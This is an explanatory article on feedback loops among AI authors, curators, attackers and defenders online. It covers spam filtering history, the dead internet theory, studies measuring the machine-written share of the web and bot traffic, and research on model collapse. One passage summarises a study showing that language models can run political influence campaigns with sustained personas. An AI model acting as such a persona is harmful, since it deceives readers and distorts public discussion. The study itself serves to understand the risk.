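# When AI systems write, rank, attack and defend online content: the feedback loops and the place of people in them

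## Four roles, one loop: the ideas needed to follow the cases

Somebody writes a piece of online content, and somebody else, or a program, chooses which pieces each reader sees. People promoting a product or a cause try to influence that choice, and other people try to catch them. For a long time, people did most of this work with some help from software. Software now does a large share of it. It relied at first on fixed rules and simple statistics and, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, has used large language models (LLMs). These are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and they write by making that prediction repeatedly.

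The author produces content, and the curator selects or ranks it. The attacker distorts it on purpose, by planting false material or gaming the ranking, and the defender detects or corrects the distortion. One person or program can fill two of these four roles at once. A spammer, for example, can be both author and attacker. According to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026), generative AI writes some of the health information people come across online and increasingly also selects what they come across, faster than anyone can review the result.

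Each job's output is also input for the others. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes how older language models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones, because developers train new models largely on text from the public web, where machine-written pages are accumulating. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes part of its own later input.

### How the jobs passed to software

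Of the four roles, attack and defence came first, with junk mail. *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Spam* (Templeton, 2003) traces junk mail to 3 May 1978, when Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker DEC, invited every user of the Arpanet (the internet's forerunner) on the American west coast to a product show. He took the addresses from a printed directory and had a colleague send the message. The mail program accepted only 320 addresses, and the rest spilled into the body of the message. The defence was also manual: the agency that ran the network rang Thuerk's boss to complain.

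Sixteen years later, in April 1994, the attackers were two Phoenix lawyers named Canter and Siegel. As Templeton recounts in *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse*, they paid a programmer to write a small program that put their advertisement for green-card services in every discussion group on Usenet. Usenet was then the world's largest conferencing system, with several thousand groups. Users retaliated by hand and jammed the lawyers' phones and fax machines. Software that automatically sent out cancellation messages eventually held Usenet spam down.

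Filters that work by fixed rules need someone to keep writing the rules. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months doing that for his own mail. A rule that checked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his genuine mail, but the last few per cent of spam proved very hard to recognise, and stricter rules threw out more genuine messages. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a filter that learned from examples instead. It started from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 genuine ones and calculated, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. For a new message, it took the fifteen words with probabilities furthest from 0.5 and combined them by Bayes' rule. Two words with probabilities of 0.9, for instance, give a combined probability of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The filter treated any message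 that scored above 0.9 as spam. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no genuine messages. Graham later told Haskins in an interview that the idea was not new, but earlier filters of this kind had worked so badly that they put people off it.

Graham wanted every user to have two delete buttons, one ordinary and one for spam, so that the filter could keep learning from both. Each press of the spam button is an outside signal, which means information that enters a loop from people or the world and not from the loop's own earlier output. Templeton pointed out that learning filters adjust only by letting some spam through, so somebody has to look at a little of it to keep the filter current.

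Curation also moved toward automation in the 1990s. Brin and Page (1998), in the paper that introduced Google, observed that lists maintained by people, such as Yahoo's, covered popular topics well but were subjective, expensive and slow to improve, and could not cover every obscure topic. Their search engine relied heavily on the links between pages to rank them. A link usually meant that a person had judged another page worth visiting, so the automatic ranking still used evidence from people. Advertisers were already trying to mislead search engines when the paper appeared.

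Social networks and video sites rank content largely by engagement, meaning measured reactions such as clicks, watching time, likes and replies. *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017) reduces the work of such a "curator algorithm" to repeatedly choosing which part of the available content to show a user at that moment. The user's reaction informs the next choice. Engagement is an outside signal as long as it comes from people, but it takes little effort to produce, and attackers counterfeit it with automated accounts that like, follow and repost.

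Writing was the last of the four roles to be automated. Content farms, companies that publish pages in bulk to catch search traffic, long depended on freelancers, some of whom earned $3.50 an article. LLMs removed most of that cost. They also blurred the line between curating and writing by making possible answer engines, search products that read web pages and write one answer from them. These usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents when a question is asked and the LLM answers from those instead of relying on what it learned in training. *Algorithmically Curated Lies* (2024) noted that systems for organising online information were adopting conversational interfaces of this sort.

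An AI agent is an LLM with a goal and the means to act on it, such as by browsing or posting. Agents appeal to attackers because they reduce the need for human labor. According to *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), earlier influence campaigns needed large teams, hand-written scripts or crude bots, but language models can do the same work with very little human intervention. The study tested how consistently models could maintain a political persona while responding to real material from online discussion boards. A small language model judged the responses, with no human evaluators. This is evidence that such an automated pipeline can run, but it doesn't show that anyone has run one, or that readers would find the personas as consistent as the judging model did.

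### What a loop does to an error

A loop can go wrong without any attacker. In March 1993 Richard Depew, who wanted Usenet moderators to be able to cancel posts after they had appeared, ran a program that was meant to cancel posts from anonymous sites. According to the *ARMM* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, the program's test for anonymous posts also matched its own control messages. Each message therefore set off another with longer headers, and over 200 landed in the group where people discussed how the network was run.

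Most loops go wrong more slowly than that, and a small calculation with made-up numbers shows what decides the outcome. Suppose a program rewrites an online reference work every month, using only its own previous edition as a source. A share *a* of the old errors survives into the new edition, and the rewriting adds *b* new ones. If the old edition had *E* errors, the new one has *aE + b*. The count stops changing when *E = aE + b*, which gives *E = b/(1 − a)*, provided *a* is below 1. With *b* = 2 and no errors in the first source, the count changes as follows.

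| Share of old errors carried over (*a*) | After 1 month | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 | never |
| 1.1 | 2 | 12.2 | 31.9 | 114.5 | never |

The program makes two new mistakes a month in every row. The error count settles at 4 when *a* = 0.5 and at 20 when *a* = 0.9. When *a* = 1, nothing gets fixed, so the count rises by two a month indefinitely. When *a* is above 1, the program copies old mistakes into other entries, so the count grows faster and faster.

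An outside signal works by lowering *a*. Suppose knowledgeable readers remove some of the old errors each month. If they catch one more old error in ten, *a* drops from 0.9 to 0.8 and the settled level falls from 20 to 10. Halving the number of new mistakes would have the same effect. The level is most sensitive to *a* near 1, so if checking weakens slightly and *a* rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the level doubles from 20 to 40. In real loops, *a* also shifts as attackers adapt to the checking.

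The signal also has to actually come from outside. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) mentions that some of the people who label training data pass the work on to AI models. A developer whose labellers do this pays for human judgement and gets model output. YouTube's engineers had a related fear well before LLMs. Fake views were so common that some of them thought the detection system might start treating fake traffic as normal and flagging real viewers, a point they called "the Inversion".

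### Predictable, accurate, useful

A loop can settle into a bad state. People often treat three questions about a loop as one: whether anyone can predict its course, whether it tracks ground truth, and whether it serves the people it affects. Ground truth means a fact, or a considered human judgement, that people can check without relying on the loop's own output.

A feedback loop can be predictable and still be harmful. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) describes one on YouTube. Divisive videos performed well, the recommendation system promoted whatever performed well, and creators who noticed this made more divisive videos. Flat-earthers and anti-vaccine activists benefited, partly because they are active communities that put a lot of effort into their videos. Anyone who knew that the system optimised for engagement could have predicted this. The system worked as designed,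 responding to what people watched regardless of whether the videos were accurate.

The loop itself can even make a prediction accurate. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* uses the term "performative prediction" for predictions that guide decisions and so influence the outcome they predict. Suppose a recommender predicts that a user likes crime dramas, shows little else, and then records that the user watches crime dramas. It will score very well on accuracy. To find out what the user actually prefers, someone would have to offer a wider choice or ask.

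A more accurate system can also be less useful, and this is true even of spam filters. Graham estimated that for most users, losing a genuine message is ten times worse than receiving a junk one, so a filter that makes fewer mistakes overall can still be worse for its user if it blocks more genuine messages. He added that as filters improve, people check their spam folders less, so each genuine message wrongly sent there does more harm.

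A loop may turn out tolerably well even when nobody can foresee its course. Spammers and filter-writers have been adapting to each other for decades. When Templeton returned to the subject in 2008, people in the field still disagreed about whether good filters had merely made spammers try harder, and criminals had moved much of the spam business onto hijacked home computers. Even so, many users had fairly clean mailboxes.

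### The dead Internet theory

Popular discussion of machine-run content usually uses the term "dead Internet theory", which began as the title of a conspiracy theory and has since become a loose description. The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?* places early versions on fringe forums such as 4chan in the late 2010s. The best-known statement dates from January 2021, when, according to Futurism's *Bots on Bots*, a user named IlluminatiPirate started a thread titled "Dead Internet Theory: Most of the Internet is Fake" on the forum Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe. The user claimed that the internet had died in 2016 or early 2017 and had been more or less empty of people since, but the main thesis was that the US government was using artificial intelligence to deceive the entire population of the world.

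*The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True* (Tiffany, 2021) brought the idea to readers of *The Atlantic* that September. It opens with a string of tweets that all begin "i hate texting", come from similar-looking accounts, and had 16,000 to 48,000 likes each. Tweets like these can also come from people, who copy each other once they have worked out what a ranking system rewards. From the outside, a crowd of imitators looks much like a bot network, so it is easy to see why the tweets felt like proof.

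After ChatGPT's release, prominent people in the industry began to talk about a dead internet without alleging a conspiracy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2025 that he had never taken the theory very seriously but that a lot of Twitter accounts now seemed to be run by LLMs. A month later, Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’* that Ohanian blamed bots and "quasi-AI, LinkedIn slop". In January 2026, Ohanian and Kevin Rose relaunched Digg, a link-sharing site from 2004. It closed two months later, and one stated reason was an "unprecedented bot problem".

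Scholars have tried, with mixed success, to separate the dead internet theory's description of the web from its claim of a conspiracy. *The Dead Internet Theory* (2025), a survey, defines the theory as the replacement of a user-driven internet by a "manufactured ecosystem" of artificial interactions, a definition that fits both a deliberate plot and an accident. The computer scientist Hal Berghel separates the two more clearly. In a January 2026 article, summarised by his university, UNLV, he sets aside the conspiracy and argues that the rest of the theory predicted today's disinformation networks that rely on generative AI. The Conversation's *The dead internet theory makes eerie claims about an AI-run web* also does not treat the theory as a literal claim that most of a person's online contacts are fake.

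The feedback loops can form without a plot. Content farms seek advertising revenue, platforms seek watching time and spammers seek sales, and together they can fill a site with machine output that none of them set out to create. How much power this gives machines over people is a separate question, and Mihăilescu warns in *The 'Dead Internet Theory' and the rise of synthetic politics* that the theory's new respectability may lead people to overestimate AI's political influence. Without the plot, the theory is largely a claim about how much of the web machines write and how much of its traffic they generate.

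## How much of the web machines now write and read

Estimates of the machine-written share of the web range from a tenth to a half, mostly because the studies counted different pages. All the studies rely on AI-text detectors, which are classifiers that estimate whether an LLM wrote or heavily edited a text.

### New websites, month by month

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled new websites from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that keeps dated copies of web pages. They aimed for 10,000 addresses in each of 33 monthly intervals between August 2022 and May 2025. They took one address per host, so a content farm with a million pages counted no more than a small site. From each page they kept the longest paragraph, if it was in English and had at least 100 words, and ran it through an AI-text detector.

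The researchers used Pangram v3, a commercial product that sorts text into human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. In their own comparison of four detectors, it made no errors on texts of more than 50 words, though they tested only 20 human and 20 machine texts at each length. Pangram gave them a grant to cover the cost, but they say they applied for it after choosing the detector and that Pangram had no say in the analysis. By mid-2025, the detector classed roughly 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from about zero before ChatGPT.

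The team also tested six common fears about machine-written text. They surveyed about 300 US adults on whether they shared each fear. For each one, they then chose a measurable proxy and correlated its monthly value with the monthly share of machine text. The *p* column gives the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two were unrelated.

| Fear | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | *p* | Adults who agreed |
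|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower range of ideas | Average similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| More false statements | Share of checked claims that evidence refutes | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
| Artificially cheerful tone | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
| Fewer links to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| More words, less content | How far the text compresses | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
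| One uniform style | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

Only narrower meaning and more positive tone passed the usual threshold of *p* below 0.05. (The 75.1% may be a misprint, since the three shares given for that question add up to 110%.)

Even those two results are weaker than they look. The AI share rose throughout the period, so it will correlate with anything else that rose over the same months. If the Archive had picked up more shops and company sites each year, the average page would have become more cheerful and more like the others even if people had written every word. The *p*-values are also calculated as if the months were independent, but each month's AI share is close to the previous month's. If each series had a correlation of 0.8 with its own previous month, a standard correction would reduce the 33 months to about 7 independent observations, and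 a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be significant. Tone and similarity may well depend less on the previous month than that, which would make the correction smaller. Still, the team correlated monthly levels, and correlating month-to-month changes would have been less likely to produce a significant result by chance.

They also compared the two kinds of page directly, which doesn't depend on a trend. Machine-written pages scored 0.70 for positive sentiment against 0.34 for the rest, and were 33% more similar to each other in meaning. Some of this may reflect the kind of page, since sales copy is positive whoever writes it. The effect on the web as a whole is much smaller. When 35% of pages are machine-written, only about 12% of random pairs are both machine-written, so average similarity rises by about 4% if mixed pairs are no more alike than human pairs.

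The study found no evidence that the web is becoming less accurate, but it could easily have missed a decline. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 recruited people each checked the claims from five pages. That makes at most 250 pages, or seven or eight a month, which is too few to detect a modest rise in errors.

### A tenth of all pages, a third of the newer ones

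In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, which doesn't sell AI detectors, counted old pages as well as new ones. They drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots taken by Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 pages in all. They scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (machine) with a free Pangram model and counted any page that scored 0.2 or more as written with AI, so the total includes human writing with substantial AI editing.

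In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages met that standard. Many of the other pages were older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, the share was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they are not a random subset. The 10% and 35% figures are consistent if about a quarter of the pages in the snapshot postdate ChatGPT, or if undated pages contain less machine text than dated ones.

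The share also varies a lot by type of site.

| Domain | Flagged, early 2021 | Flagged, 2026 | Pages in 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.09% | 9.35% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.83% | 4.59% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.57% | 1.03% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.41% | 0.76% | 669 |

ChatGPT did not exist in early 2021, so the detector must have mistaken human text for machine text on nearly all of the roughly 320 .com pages it flagged then. Pew's researchers draw the same conclusion, and Pangram's stronger commercial model flagged very few pages from those years. If the detector still wrongly flags 1.09% of human .com pages and catches every machine-written one, the true share *m* for 2026 satisfies 9.35% = *m* + 1.09% × (1 − *m*), so *m* is about 8.4%, only about one percentage point below the uncorrected .com figure.

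False alarms matter a great deal for the .edu and .gov results. The detector flagged about 0.5% of .edu pages in 2021 and 2022, so about half of the roughly 16 it flagged in 2026 are probably false alarms too. It flagged about five of 669 .gov pages. False alarms alone would produce about two on average, and five or more about one time in sixteen. Machine text is clearly rare on government sites, but this sample can't establish that there is any.

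Pew's researchers also counted phrases, which requires no detector. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.87 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 2.36 in 2026, and em dashes roughly doubled. People also pick up phrases from chatbots, so these counts support the trend but don't measure its size.

### Half of new articles

The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that sells advice on winning search traffic. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English-language articles and list-style pages from Common Crawl, dated January 2020 to March 2026. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero. The share of new articles that were mainly machine-written reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It then levelled off, at 49.6%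 in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later. The three detector companies let Graphite use their products, and GPTZero's *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?* promotes the study as a partnership.

Graphite counted an article only if most of its text looked machine-written, a stricter standard than Pew's, and still found a higher share. The difference must therefore come mainly from which pages were sampled. Graphite included only pages with a hidden tag that identifies them to search engines as articles. Sites that want search traffic add such tags, and they have the most to gain from publishing cheaply in bulk. Graphite's sample also counts a bulk publisher in proportion to its output, while Dolezal and colleagues' sample counts it only once. Pew's 35% covers everything dated since late 2022, including pages from the first months, when machine text was still scarce. The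 three estimates are compatible, but all three use Pangram's technology, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between unrelated detectors would be.

Graphite suspects that growth stalled because machine-written articles do badly in search. Its study *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Machine-written articles made up 14% of the articles on those pages, 7% of those ranked first, and 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. This study used a different detector, with a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, so more than half of the 7% could be human work. Machine-written articles may also rank low for reasons other than a Google penalty. New sites with few links pointing to them rank low whoever writes them, and Graphite warns that it is hard to isolate one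 influence on ranking. The plateau could also be partly an illusion, if newer machine text gets past the detectors more often.

### How far to trust the detectors

The research organisation Epoch AI independently tested three detectors of AI-written text, using the versions available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms on 495 passages that well-known authors had written before ChatGPT. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. When LLMs wrote from a short, plain prompt, no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages. Epoch AI then showed the LLMs five passages by an author and asked for something new in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, and for scientific writing each missed about a quarter or more. The test did not cover text altered by paraphrasing tools or edited by hand.

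In Graphite's own check, Pangram had a higher false-alarm rate, flagging 1.8% of articles dated before ChatGPT as AI-written. Some of the gap may come from old articles that were later rewritten with an LLM. Graphite took its pages from a 2026 crawl and relied on their listed dates, which a site owner can leave unchanged after a rewrite. Pew's 2021 pages don't have this problem because Common Crawl saved them in 2021.

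False alarms distort estimates most where machine text is rare, as on .gov sites. Missed machine text matters more among commercial articles, where it could mean that the true share is above half. Better detectors would not settle how to count mixed work. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that a person may use AI to outline, draft, rewrite or edit, and that each study has to decide how much AI use makes a text count as machine-written.

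### Who requests the pages

The best-known figures on machine reading come from Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between millions of websites and their visitors. Cloudflare also sells tools for controlling bots, so it benefits when site owners worry about bots. On 3 June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history" and credited the growth of AI agents. Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) reported that bots made up 57.5% of traffic.

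Those percentages cover only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. A person's browser also requests images, scripts and video, which many crawlers skip, so counting only HTML raises bots' share. Bots made 35.5% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), a commercial site's summary of Cloudflare data. *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, attacks Prince for presenting the HTML figure as a fact about the whole internet.

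The claim of a "first time" is doubtful even for HTML. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that non-AI bots made half of all HTML requests at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people. People's share was 47% on 2 December 2025, still a minority, and the 42.5% recorded in June 2026 was about the same as in January 2025. Prince conceded that the data were "a bit messy" and that the date of the crossover was unclear. Rynne Whitnah of IBM, which sells software for building AI agents, said in IBM's *The web’s top user?* (2026) that bots such as scrapers and search indexers had outnumbered people for a long time.

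Most of these bots were not AI bots, at least in 2025. Belson reports that AI bots made 4.2% of HTML requests on average that year. Googlebot, which collects pages for both Google's search index and AI training, made another 4.5%. Together they made roughly a sixth of all bot requests. Among verified bots, whose operators Cloudflare can confirm, AI crawlers accounted for 20% of traffic and search crawlers for 40%. Visits that chatbots make to answer users' questions grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, but from a very low base.

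Requests are also a poor measure of attention. Thubron (2026), in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, describes Prince's example of a person shopping for a camera, who might visit five websites, while an AI agent doing the same job could visit 5,000. If one shopper in a thousand used such an agent, it would make 5,000 visits and the other 999 shoppers would make 4,995, so bots would account for most of the traffic even though almost everyone still browsed for themselves. People also still do most of the watching and scrolling, which generates few page requests for the time it takes.

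Site owners lose visitors when a machine reads in a person's place. Cloudflare divides the number of pages a company's bots fetch by the number of visitors that company's services send back. For most of 2025, Google's ratio was between 3 and 30 pages per visitor. OpenAI's reached 3,700, and Anthropic's ranged from about 25,000 to 100,000 in the second half of the year. Most AI crawling gathered training data, and at its peak this crawling was seven to eight times as large as crawling for AI search. A machine-written article that hardly anyone finds through Google can therefore still end up in the next model's training data. Model collapse, the gradual loss of rare content and then of quality, could begin this way.

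## Models trained on the output of earlier models

A model trained on text from the web learns partly from text that earlier models wrote. The developer curates the training text by deciding which pages to keep. This loop tends to lose material because each model learns from a limited sample of what exists, and its output is a limited sample of what it learned.

### How rare material disappears

Suppose 1% of a large collection of documents are about a minor dialect, and a model learns from 100 documents picked at random. The chance that none of the 100 is about the dialect is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens and each later model learns only from the previous model's output, the dialect never returns. If the dialect survives the first round, it can still disappear in a later one. With 100 documents a round, the chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds, 73% after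 five and 84% after ten.

A larger sample protects the dialect but not much rarer subjects. In a collection of a million documents, a subject that makes up 1% is safe, but one that makes up a millionth has the same 37% chance of vanishing in the first round. If the process runs long enough, a single item replaces all the others, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls "total collapse".

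Numbers also tend to lose their spread if you draw *n* values from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable), and keep repeating this with *n* values drawn from the latest curve. The fitted variance comes out slightly low on average because it measures distances from the sample's own mean, and the sample as a whole always lies closer to that mean than to the true one. Each round multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/*n*). With *n* = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

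A few runs that keep much more of their variance pull that average up. A standard approximation puts the median run at about 13% of its starting variance. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the low estimate and keeps the average variance where it started, but the median run still falls to about 36% after 100 rounds. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this correction the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1.

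Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of error besides sampling. First, a model may be too simple for its data. A single bell curve fitted to data with two humps, for example, puts many of its values in the gap between them, where the original had few or none. Second, the training procedure can add errors even when the model is flexible enough. The next model learns these errors from its training data, so the loop produces new false material while it loses rare true material. The paper calls the loss of rare material "early" model collapse. In "late" collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

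### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint, and *Nature* published their results in July 2024. Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and had the model predict the 64 tokens that followed each block. The predictions formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They repeated the cycle for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

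Each model was scored by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. The extra training on real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose again by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

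Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about churches. Given the same prompt, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Two features of the design probably made the damage worse. The researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so discards unusual ones. They also discarded all earlier text at each generation, except in the version that kept 10% of the original data. Developers have no reason to do that, and the mild damage in the 10% version suggested that keeping old text might matter a great deal.

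### Replacing old data or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing earlier training data with adding to it. The researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a set of children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of the same size for training the next. Error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier ones. Adding stories also gave later models more training data, so the researchers ran a check in which purely synthetic (machine-written) sets grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit of accumulation came partly from keeping the original stories.

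They also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number from *d* inputs. Each round adds *T* data points with random noise of variance *σ²*, and only the first round's data are real. For the *n*th model, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is

- *σ²d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*, if each round's data replace the last round's;
- *σ²d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n²*), if the data accumulate.

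An earlier paper by Dohmatob and colleagues derived the first formula. The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many models follow. Accumulation limits the damage because the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the fitted line only 1/*i* as far as it would if the batch were all the data, and the error is the square of that movement.

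The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. The last column adds a comparison with real data, assuming that *T* is much larger than *d*.

| Model in the chain | Synthetic data replace old | Replace old, but in growing amounts | Synthetic data accumulate with old | All new data are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

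Accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, but the hundredth model's error is still 63% higher than the first's, even though it trains on a hundred times as much data. The same amount of real data would have cut the error by about 99%, but synthetic data add no new information in this setting.

The web resembles the accumulating version. Only about a tenth of the pages in Pew's latest sample were machine-written, so most of the older human web is still available for training. But a developer with a fixed budget may train on only a sample of the growing data, and the formula doesn't cover that case. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that error seems to level off in that case too, but that nobody had yet proved it.

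The language result also comes from unusually simple text. The experiment used TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote at a kindergarten reading level, so even the "real" data were machine-written and probably held little rare material to lose. The team's results on photographs of faces were less reassuring, because error still rose from round to round with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

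### What 1% of synthetic data does

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite: as little as 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. They also used linear regression, but asked what happens as the training set grows while the synthetic share stays the same. When there are many more data points than inputs, the error is approximately

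*σ²d*/*n* + *p²c²*.

Here *n* is the total number of data points, *p* is the share that is synthetic, and *c²* is the average squared difference between the true rule's answers and those of the synthetic data's rule. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second doesn't depend on *n*, so it sets a floor under the error.

With the made-up values *σ²* = 1, *d* = 100 and *c²* = 1, the floor is 0.0001 if 1% of the data are synthetic, and the model needs a million data points before the floor makes up half of its error. At 10% synthetic data, the floor is 0.01 and the model reaches that point at 10,000 data points. At 35%, the share that Dolezal and colleagues measured among new websites, the floor is about 0.12 and the model reaches that point at roughly 800. The floor is proportional to *c²*, so better synthetic data lower it.

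"Collapse" in this paper therefore means that extra data stop reducing the error, possibly when it is already very low. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still includes the claim that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, which readers who remember the jackrabbit example will take to mean something much worse. Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data as any data that follow a different rule from the real data, so systematically mistaken human writing would have the same effect.

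The result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who emphasise that error stays bounded in their accumulating chain. Error in that chain also stops falling, and Dohmatob and colleagues emphasise this kind of floor.

The evidence for such a floor in language models is weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues had a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters write children's stories, mixed them with the original set in varying proportions, and trained new models on the mixtures. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement that came with more data. The researchers expected this to lead to a plateau eventually, but the curves they describe show a delay. They also trained larger models on synthetic text alone. These did better at first, but past about 30 billion tokens the smaller models had lower error. This suggests that scale may not solve the problem, though these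 models were tiny by commercial standards and no real developer trains only on one small model's stories.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Three define it as a rise in average error on real data, but differ on whether the rise must be catastrophic, unlimited, or of any size. A fourth concerns how much a model gains from additional data. The other four concern the model's output: its variety shrinks towards zero, distinct groups in the data merge or vanish, rare cases vanish, or the model starts to produce things unlike anything in the original data.

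Researchers who define collapse differently can disagree about the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues found that a standard error measure for generated faces doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the levelling-off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. The definition can also shift within one paper. Shumailov and colleagues proved that their fitted bell curve on average ends up arbitrarily far from the original, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the curve's centre drifts, which is separate from the loss of rare values.

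By December 2025 the field still had no general definition, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025).

Schaeffer and colleagues weighted the studies by how closely they matched the way leading companies train models, with growing datasets, better filtering, and old data kept alongside new. They concluded that a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error is unlikely, but that models will lose some rare material, and they didn't claim to know how much or how fast. Two of the group's four members, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so the group is not neutral. Still, its main premise is hard to dispute, because training a model doesn't remove older data from the internet.

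Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about timing is less convincing because it concerns total collapse, which is the last stage. In the simple sampling process described above, the expected number of rounds before total collapse grows in proportion to the size of the sample and the variety of the original data. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. But an item that occurs about once in the whole sample has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, whatever the sample's size, and language contains a great many such items. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that rare material disappears earlier, and they simulate the gradual loss as well as total collapse.

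### Checking the output before reusing it

Developers usually check synthetic data before reusing it. They may filter it with grammar checkers, human raters or another model acting as judge. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what such a check, or verifier, adds. The verifier in their linear model uses an imperfect estimate of the true rule. It accepts each synthetic data point that lies close enough to the estimate's prediction and rejects the rest, and the next model trains on the accepted points.

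Each time a verifier accepts or rejects an output, it adds a little of its knowledge to the loop. If the verifier is a person or a test against the world, that knowledge comes from outside the loop and can more than make up for what sampling loses. In one experiment, researchers trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a verifier. The digits became sharper, until they looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. Without the filter, they degraded badly. No new images were added after the first 500, so the improvement had to come from the verifier.

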